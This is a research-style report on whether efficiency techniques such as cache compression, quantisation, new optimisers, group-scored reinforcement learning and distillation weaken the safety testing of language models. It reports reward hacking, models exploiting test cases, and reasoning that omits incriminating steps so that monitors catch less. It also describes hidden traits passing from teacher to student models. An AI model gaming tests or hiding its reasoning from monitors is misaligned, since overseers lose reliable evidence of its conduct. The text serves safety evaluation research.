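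Controlled comparisons exist only for compression that researchers imposed on finished models. In one of them, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), researchers stored the cache with fewer and fewer bits per number and gave each model the same 320 harmful requests. These are the refusal rates for five of the models:

| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
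| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

At 4 bits and above, no model's refusal rate changed by more than about two points. At 3 bits, the rate fell 19 points for DeepSeek's model and rose 11 for Llama, and at 2 bits every model refused far less. A lab that had tested only Gemma at 3 bits would have concluded that the setting was harmless, which was wrong for DeepSeek's model.

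A model's refusal rate can stay nearly the same even when its responses to many individual requests change. Mixtral refused 120 of the 320 requests with an uncompressed cache and 123 with a 4-bit one. With the 4-bit cache, it answered 19 requests it had previously refused and refused 22 it had previously answered. The overall score would therefore carry over, but a red-teamer's note that the model refuses a particular request might not.

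Other methods discard whole tokens from the cache. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that these methods preserve accuracy on long-context benchmarks but make models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, a result that held across ten random seeds and two kinds of attack. The methods keep the tokens that score as most useful for the task, so they may discard tokens that matter for a refusal.

These experiments probably overstate the risk from techniques like DeepSeek Sparse Attention. The models in them had never trained with a damaged cache, whereas Z.ai gave its model 20 billion tokens to adjust to the new attention. A lab can also do its safety training after the switch, so that the model learns to refuse with the attention it will use. How much this helps is unknown, because nobody seems to have published the refusal rates of two otherwise identical models with and without trained-in sparse attention,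 although Z.ai had suitable models. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 can't settle the question, because they had no version with the older attention for comparison.

### Low-precision arithmetic

A developer can train a model in low precision, or train it in 16 bits and then round the finished weights (quantisation). Engineers use "FP8", an 8-bit format, as the name for several variants of both methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that these variants aren't interchangeable, so evidence that one is harmless doesn't show that the others are.

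Comparisons of low-precision training look reassuring, but they are limited. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the 8-bit training loss of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss over 900 billion tokens. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) compared the same two formats on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and four reasoning scores changed by −2.5 to +0.7 points. In *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained in 4 bits had a final loss 0.84% higher than the 16-bit version's and an average accuracy 0.1 points lower.

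A lab that adopts a rival's method can't confirm such results with a quick trial. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared 4-bit recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on up to a trillion tokens, and the ranking of the recipes settled only after a large part of the run. Short trials detected outright failures but couldn't predict whether accuracy would hold at full scale.

All these comparisons concern loss or general ability. No published study seems to compare the refusals of a model trained in low precision with those of an otherwise identical model trained in 16-bit. The nearest evidence comes from quantisation-aware training, in which developers simulate rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that this method tends to weaken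 safety training, while results for rounding after training are inconclusive.

Rounding a model's weights after training is easy to study because the original model is still available for comparison. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values. The rounding errors are small, but they can change one of the first few words of a reply, and those words largely determine whether the model refuses.

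Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, ran the most careful comparison of this kind, on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One test used 562 harmful requests and measured how often a model carried on with an answer that had already begun to comply. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the first and Llama-3.2-3B in the second, but in opposite directions. The table gives the change from the 16-bit original in percentage points:

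| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, default method | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 4-bit, AWQ method | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 format | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M format | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Random errors as large as the default method's (average of six) | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Llama's 4-bit copy looks safer here, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it had become more likely to refuse, not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

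In the last row of the table, random errors of the same size pushed the models in both directions and roughly cancelled out, so the size of the rounding error can't account for the shifts in the other rows. The error's exact pattern seems to matter. When Kaya reversed the sign of every error, the estimates changed sign too, though neither reversed effect was statistically significant on its own. With only half of the real error, Llama complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often, but its predictions on harmless text hardly changed, so a lab that checked only the copy's general quality would have missed the difference.

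These shifts are also easy to miss in a small safety test. Between the original Qwen2.5-3B and its default 4-bit copy, the answers to 68 of 562 requests changed from harmless to harmful, and 33 changed the other way. In a test of 100 requests, those counts would be about 12 and 6, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger drops. The study covered 45 compressed versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, while refusals changed by less than three points in versions with 5, 6 or 8 bits. Wee,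 Kim and colleagues had already shown in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) that a compressed model can predict text nearly as well as before and still lose much of its safety training.

The two 2026 studies got conflicting results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. With AWQ, Kadadekar found that refusals fell by 23 points, while Kaya found no significant change. With GPTQ, Kadadekar found that refusals fell by 21 points, while Kaya found that compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5 points. The studies used different software and prompts, which may explain the conflict. It also fits Kaya's conclusion that each copy has its own pattern of errors, so two copies with the same label can behave differently.

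*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models at three levels of precision on harmful medical requests. In 16 bits, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the models, a wider range than rounding caused in any single model, although two models lost a substantial share of their refusals at 4 bits. All the models in the refusal comparisons are also much smaller than a flagship model, and the review mentioned above cites evidence that larger models behave more consistently when compressed. The results support relying on earlier tests much more after a change to 8 bits than after a change to 4.

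### New optimisers

AdamW, the standard optimiser, sets the size of each adjustment separately for every weight. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the claimed saving from Muon at about half the computation and lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers adopted it.

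A new optimiser changes every weight in the finished model, although it looks like the most harmless of the four techniques because the architecture and the way the model runs stay the same. A lab can convert an existing model to sparse attention or round its weights, and then compare the result with the original. But to benefit fully from a new optimiser, it has to pretrain a new model, so earlier safety results carry over only if the new model happens to have learned similar things to the old one.

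After pretraining, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. If the optimiser affects how readily a model learns and forgets, it could also affect how well that refusal training lasts. Three studies from 2026 examined forgetting in general, and their results conflict.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) used GPT-2-sized models and found that a model forgets less when it is fine-tuned with the same optimiser used for pretraining. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), which included open models of up to 14 billion parameters, found that keeping the same optimiser reduced forgetting somewhat, but that switching did little harm to final performance. In its reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, forgetting depended more on how far the model's outputs had moved from their starting point than on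 the optimiser. Because it included larger models, the second paper is the better guide to what a commercial lab would see.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) may explain some of the disagreement. After fine-tuning, the Muon models did better than the AdamW models when pretraining had used little data, but worse when it had used a lot. A lab that tested Muon only in small runs would therefore see an advantage that becomes a disadvantage with more pretraining data. The study links the gap to how well a model withstands small changes to its weights. Rounding is one such change, so a lab that adopts Muon and a 4-bit format together should test the combination rather than add up separate results.

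How much a model forgets about earlier tasks is only a rough guide to whether it will still refuse harmful requests. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of refusals, long-context behaviour or dangerous capabilities in models that differ only in which of the two optimisers trained them. For now, any claim that Muon leaves safety unchanged rests on the absence of reported problems.

### Scores that change with the test

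If a model's safety score changes after a lab adopts a technique, the lab may blame the technique when the change came from the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much test conditions affect safety scores, using six leading models, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. In a further experiment, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the safety score by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The two forms also needed different scoring methods, so the higher scores may not mean that the models behaved more safely.

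The software around the model had a smaller effect on average. Scores fell by 0.8 points under each of two common arrangements, one where the model alternates between reasoning and acting and one where several agents cooperate. A third arrangement, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered scores by 7.3 points. It often dropped the answer options, so the copies were in effect given a different test. On the sycophancy benchmark, this arrangement lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so a lab can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

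Gringras built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test, but there was still an average drop without that model. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, so tests for weapons or hacking skills may or may not show effects of the same size.

The scoring method can create differences too. Gringras found that replacing the AI judge with a search for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) describes the same problem under cache compression, where a keyword count shows fewer refusals but a trained classifier doesn't. In Kaya's main test on Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit shift was 6.2 points when scored by the AI judge and 19.4 when scored by human labels, though the human figure had a wide margin of error. The gap arose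 partly because the judge tended not to count answers that the length limit had cut off just as they began to comply.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in tests of whether narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more widely. The measured rates depended on the small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds, and models with similar overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways. A new model could therefore have the same overall rate as the old one and still have faults the old one lacked.

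Differences between models can also be due to chance. *What Broke & Why* retracts an earlier finding that a model trained in 16 bits beat a 4-bit one by 6.7 points on a mathematics competition. The test had 30 problems, so the difference was only two problems. With four repetitions, the 4-bit model was 2.5 points ahead, but that difference wasn't significant either.

A lab can rule out many of these errors by running its old model through the new tests. If it took the technique from a rival, comparing its scores with those in the rival's system card is a much weaker check, because the rival probably used different prompts, software and judges, and those differences alone could produce a gap of 10 or even 20 points.

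## Copied reinforcement learning recipes and distillation

Reinforcement learning and distillation are meant to change a model's behaviour, whereas a new number format or optimiser changes it only as a side effect. In reinforcement learning, the lab decides which answers earn a reward, and in distillation it decides which model the new one imitates.

Scores in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) give an idea of how large the effect can be. DeepSeek trained two models from the same base, so they shared an architecture and a pretraining run. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 77.9% on the AIME mathematics competition and 46.6% on an instruction-following test. An early version of R1, fine-tuned on a few thousand rewritten examples of reasoning, scored 59.0% and 71.7% on the same tests. (Mercer and colleagues gave R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%, presumably from an earlier version of the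 paper.) By comparison, switching a small model from 16-bit to 8-bit training changed its reasoning scores by at most 2.5 points.

### The group-scored recipe

DeepSeek published its cheap method of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and called it Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well an answer will score. That helper is usually about as large as the model it helps, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the procedure compares each answer's reward with the others:

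advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a model gives 16 answers, of which four are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group because every advantage is zero.

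Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. The other penalizes drift from a reference model, with the penalty multiplied by a coefficient β. DeepSeek set β at 0.04 in its 2024 experiments and at 0.001 for R1-Zero. It also replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps of R1-Zero's 10,400-step run, so R1-Zero could end up far from where it started.

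For R1-Zero, DeepSeek also replaced the trained reward model of 2024 with automatic checks. A program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran its code on test cases. Answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. Nobody had to rate answers, which is much of the reason the recipe is cheap. GRPO itself may save less than its popularity suggests. DeepSeek found that PPO came close to GRPO's results on a mathematics test after careful tuning, though it did considerably worse with its usual settings.

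To train the full R1 model, DeepSeek also labelled the answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, trained a safety reward model on them, and trained a separate one for helpfulness. DeepSeek still rated R1's built-in safety as only moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and outside testers found R1 easy to jailbreak.

An adopting lab can take the scoring formula and the automatic checks straight from the paper, but not the labelled safety data, because DeepSeek didn't publish its training data. The Hong Kong group that replicated R1-Zero in five days used only mathematics problems and had no safety stage. That was reasonable for a research project, but a company that stopped there would have copied the easy part of the recipe without the safety training. Copying can weaken safety in this way even without pressure from competitors.

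### Refusals after reinforcement learning

A reward for correct mathematics neither encourages nor punishes refusing a request for a weapon. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out when refusals should survive such training. In their theory, a model responding to a prompt picks one of several paths, each with a fixed chance of success and a fixed chance of being safe. Training multiplies the probability of each path by a weight, exp(chance of success / β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. For each prompt,

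change in safety ≤ |covariance of safety and weight| / average weight.

If successful paths are as safe as unsuccessful ones, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Suppose half the paths succeed, and 70% of the successful ones are safe compared with 90% of the others. Before training, 80% of paths are safe. Training to the optimum lowers this to 75% with a β of 1 and to 70% with a β of 0.1. At DeepSeek's 0.001, the KL penalty would have almost no effect, so preserving safety would depend entirely on success and safety being unrelated.

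The theory also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for mathematics and for questions about weapons. Cho and colleagues therefore gave 1,418 harmful prompts to models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, and had two automatic classifiers judge the answers. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code barely changed how harmful the answers were. Two other models, s1.1 and OpenThinker, became clearly less safe after their developers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

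The result is encouraging for labs that copy the recipe, but it has limits. Three of the six reinforcement learning models started from base versions of Qwen, which rarely refused requests to begin with, so training had few refusals to remove. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on simple mathematics problems and stopped early, whereas a commercial lab trains for much longer and on harder tasks. They also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning eroded safety. Their most useful comparison is between the 32-billion-parameter models, because the one trained by reinforcement learning and the two fine-tuned ones all started from the same version of Qwen, which already had its safety training.

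Reinforcement learning seems to do more damage to another kind of refusal, saying "I don't know." *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reviews research in which models stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer and gave confident wrong ones instead. This happens because the scoring rewards guessing. In the group of 16 answers above, "I don't know" would get −0.58, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might get +1.73.

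This can distort a test of dangerous capabilities. For example, the old model might decline to answer 40 questions on a 100-question biology test with four options per question. If the new model guesses at those 40, its score rises by about 10 points even though it has learned no biology. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by counting unanswered questions separately.

Developers can also use the efficient recipe to strengthen refusals. *Self-ReSET* (2026) starts the model partway through an unsafe line of reasoning and rewards it for recovering, using a variant of group scoring. The reward also covers helpfulness on harmless requests, because a model rewarded only for safety could learn to refuse everything.

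### Exploiting the score

Reinforcement learning also strengthens answers that score well for the wrong reasons, a problem researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests might write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results.

DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it was worried about reward hacking. A reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, and the model being trained finds more of them the longer training lasts. Writing and general conversation can't be checked automatically, so DeepSeek used reward models for them, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

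Automatic checks are harder to fool, but it is still possible. R1's training included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess earned the reward 12.5% to 25% of the time, regardless of the reasoning before it. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it couldn't check them reliably. For code, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test cases for 7,655 competition problems. DeepSeek then discarded the cases that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that caught known incorrect ones.

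A lab that copies the scoring formula but writes weaker tests may therefore produce a model that cheats more. The model's benchmark scores might not reveal the problem if the benchmarks share the training tests' weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, argues that rewards and benchmarks share this defect because each stands in for something harder to measure. It cites a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on leading models that exploited visible test cases or the test software instead of doing the task. The review warns that these examples occurred under particular conditions and don't show how common cheating is.

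Developers can test for cheating directly, as Google did when it found that Gemini 4 Neon took shortcuts on 2.45% of coding tasks. A lab considering group scoring would want to know how often models cheat under it and under the older method. No published research seems to compare the two using the same tasks and checks.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and evaluators read those steps for signs of cheating, harmful plans or awareness of being tested. Some training makes the steps less informative, which harms the model and also makes the evaluation less reliable.

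DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards only for the final answer and the format, and the model's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Mercer and colleagues wondered whether a model might do better if it could reason in any language, or in code, and translate only the answer. A lab that cares mostly about benchmark scores has a reason to try that, though its evaluators would then be able to read less of the model's reasoning.

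Readable reasoning can also mislead users. To prepare R1's first training examples, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, then had a language model rewrite more of it the same way, so R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it chose this style itself and warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Mercer and colleagues report that users found R1's self-doubting reasoning honest and therefore trusted it more.

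R1's safety reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer. This discourages harmful content in the reasoning, which is useful because users can read it. But a model could also earn the reward by leaving incriminating steps out of its reasoning and behaving as before. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites evidence that reasoning can diverge from the final answer even while accuracy improves. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability, meaning that written reasoning had become a less dependable way to detect misbehaviour.

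An invented example shows how this could reverse a safety result. Suppose an old model cheats on 2% of tasks and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 90% of the cases, for a recorded rate of 1.8%. A new model cheats on 3% of tasks, but its reasoning is less informative and the monitor catches only half, so the recorded rate is 1.5%. The developer would wrongly conclude that the new model cheats less. Google's monitor raised fewer alerts for Gemini 4 Neon than for Carbon, which probably reflects better behaviour, since the monitor also checks the model's actions. To confirm this, a developer would have to plant known cases of misbehaviour and measure how many the monitor catches in each model.

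### What a student learns from its teacher

In distillation, a "student" model trains on answers supplied by a "teacher" model. Developers use it to pass on skills, and it works well. Mercer and colleagues note that small models trained on R1's outputs did better than they would have if DeepSeek had applied the same reinforcement learning to them directly. The versions with 32 and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on some mathematics and coding tasks. A fairly cheap round of distillation can therefore make earlier tests of the student's dangerous capabilities outdated.

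A model can also adopt another model's style, sometimes by accident. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include generated text in the pretraining data for V3, R1's base model, but found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A lab can therefore pick up traces of a rival's model without sending it a question. This weakens any accusation of distillation based only on two models sounding alike.

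A student model learns its teacher's refusals only if the training examples contain them, and developers often filter them out unintentionally. DeepSeek, for instance, kept R1-Zero's outputs as training examples only when the final answer was correct and the format readable. A student trained on thousands of solved mathematics problems gets no examples of refusal.

The two models that became less safe in the study by Cho and colleagues fit this account, because both were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. LatticeFlow AI's low cybersecurity ranking for small models trained on R1's outputs is also consistent with it. But neither result shows that R1's own faults caused the problem. Earlier research cited by Cho and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, regardless of who wrote the examples. To separate the two causes, researchers would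 have to train the same student model on matching answers from a safer and a less safe teacher. As of early 2025, Mercer and colleagues considered the effect of distillation on a model's values an open question.

In April, the White House raised a different concern about guardrails, warning that distillation can remove protections that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A model could lose those protections and still refuse to help with weapons, or keep them and stop refusing, so evaluators would have to test for each separately.

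### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure and repeat it with variations in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked about its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the training.

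Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only four animals. Nief and colleagues got it to work with several more, but they also found that it depends heavily on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

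B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. The effect was usually weak at low ranks, stronger at middle ones and weak again at high ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights directly.

It also depended on the system prompt, a short text that tells the model what it is. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves when the teacher loved wolves. Before training, the student's figure was 8.9%.

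| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You are Qwen" | "You are Qwen" | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| "You are Qwen" | None | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| "You are Qwen" | "You are ChatGPT" | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | None | 13.0 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

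The fourth and last rows describe the same students. At rank 8, they mentioned wolves in 98% of answers with the system prompt they were trained with, but in less than 1% with a different one. An evaluator who tests a distilled model with a different system prompt from the one used in its training could therefore miss a hidden trait almost entirely. The figures in the third row are probably due mostly to the ChatGPT prompt itself, because students trained with no system prompt scored about the same with it.

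Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That may be right for small open models. But OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether it also holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the largest models in which Cloud and colleagues saw the effect. The results for open models also conflict. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report one in a Llama model and a Gemma model. They found that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened the effect by a factor of 1.3 in Llama and 1.9 in Gemma.

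*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes subliminal learning, the passing of hidden traits from teacher to student, as most consistent when both models come from the same base model. A lab that harvests answers from a rival's closed model has a different base model, so by this account hidden traits are unlikely to pass. They are more likely to pass when a company distils its own large model into a smaller relative, or when two labs build on the same open weights. However, the same paper cites a 2026 study in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a wide range of subjects. A lab trying to acquire a rival's general abilities would ask a similarly wide range of questions.

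Checking the data won't reliably find such traits, because the examples look harmless. Hadley and Gultepe suggest checking how the examples would change the student's weights instead. When they gave teachers traits by altering their internal activity, those weight changes correlated with the alteration. An earlier experiment cited by Nief and colleagues stopped traits from passing to the student by excluding from training the few tokens on which teacher and student disagreed.

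Testing the student for the teacher's known faults may not be enough either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on number sequences often became more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, sometimes instead of the teacher's trait itself. The study measured relative gains, though, so a trait could become several times as likely and still be rare.

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and from harmless preferences such as favourite animals. It is unclear whether a dangerous habit would pass as easily, or at all, in a model a hundred times larger.

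### The dispute over distillation

Labs have always learned from each other's papers with little complaint, but distillation has become a diplomatic problem. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fake accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

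If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported yielded 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. That is too few to replace pretraining, but harvested answers could contribute a lot to post-training, where R1's reinforcement learning used only about 150,000 questions. Models also acquire most of their manner and their refusals in post-training.

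In September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. They also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its reported training cost of $5.6 million, according to Osmonbekov. If the agencies are right, Z.ai's GLM models combine DeepSeek's sparse attention with training on copied outputs, and outside safety tests of these models measure the effect of both.

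The accusations come from companies and a government with an interest in the outcome, and they concern conduct that outsiders can hardly check. Reuters relied on public records instead, reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents in November 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and made 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. The review shows that distillation is common and has moved from universities into industry, though published projects of this size don't prove that anyone secretly collected millions of answers.

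When US officials raised the matter in July, Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting on cases of intellectual-property theft. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the American agencies also call distillation legitimate, but object to covert collection through misused accounts and disguised connections. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so the dispute is largely about permission.

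The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The answer affects whether evaluators should look mainly for faults copied from the rival's model or for new ones.

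The dispute makes it harder for evaluators to find out which case they are dealing with. A lab that names its teacher model in a system card might be admitting to a breach of contract, and since July the US Treasury Secretary has threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale distillation. Accused companies therefore have good reason not to disclose the source of their training data, even to evaluators.

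## When company rules and laws require a new evaluation

A developer that keeps its training methods secret may still have to test the resulting model, because company policies and some laws contain triggers for a new evaluation. Some triggers apply once training has used more than a set number of FLOP. Others apply when a model can do much more than its predecessors, or comes close to a level of ability that the developer has defined as dangerous. A third kind applies when a developer has changed a model so much that the old results may not describe it. None of these triggers depends on whether the developer invented a technique, such as an optimiser, or copied it from a rival.

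### Just below 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing.

Suppose a lab needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with its usual recipe. It then copies a technique that triples efficiency, and trains an equally capable model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The old model was above the line and the new one is 60% below it, though it can do the same things. A trigger based on effective compute would catch the new model:

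effective compute = 4 × 10²⁴ × 3 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The weak point of this trigger is that someone has to measure the efficiency gain. The model in the example exceeds the threshold only if the gain is above 2.5. If the true gain is 2.4, its effective compute is 9.6 × 10²⁴ and no test is required.

To measure the gain, a lab trains models with both recipes and compares how much computation each needs to reach the same error. At full size, the run with the old recipe would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as the run with the new one. Labs therefore measure the gain on small models and extrapolate. This is risky because Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains grow with the size of the run. They also found that gains overlap. Two copied techniques that each reduce computation by a factor of 1.7 should together reduce it by a factor of 2.9, but if they overlap and the combined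 factor is only 2.3, the model stays below the threshold for a new evaluation.

The choice of test and the choice of reference recipe matter too. A technique may help more with programming than with biology, and a lab that compares each year's recipe only with the previous year's can make three twofold gains in a row without recording the combined eightfold gain. A regulator would have trouble checking any of this from outside, but it can estimate a FLOP count from a model's size and the amount of training data.

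A plain FLOP threshold misses only some kinds of saving. Low-precision arithmetic leaves the count roughly unchanged, but a better optimiser or a mixture of experts lowers it. With distillation, the student's count can be small because most of the computation went into the teacher.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach higher performance with the compute it already has. In the example, a lab limited to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP can now build a model that used to take three times as much compute. A lab that still uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP gets a model with an effective compute of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

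A fixed FLOP threshold still covers the lab that trains with the most compute, which is probably the first to reach a new dangerous capability, but it misses smaller labs that reach the same capability later with less compute. This gap is tolerable if the first lab's tests lead to defences before the smaller labs catch up, but less so if a smaller lab publishes its weights or gives its model weak safeguards.

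### Effective-compute intervals in earlier policies

Three leading developers once used effective compute to decide when to test again. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. From October 2024, Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

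The next table applies the effective-compute part of each rule to a lab that has adopted a technique that makes training three times as efficient since its last evaluation. It leaves out the time-based conditions, which would eventually have required the lab to run a new evaluation.

| Interval | Half the old computation (1.5 times the effective compute) | The same computation (3 times) | 1.5 times the computation (4.5 times) |
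| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023: more than 2 times | No new tests | New tests | New tests |
| Anthropic, 2024: 4 times | No new tests | No new tests | New tests |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: 6 times | No new tests | No new tests | No new tests |

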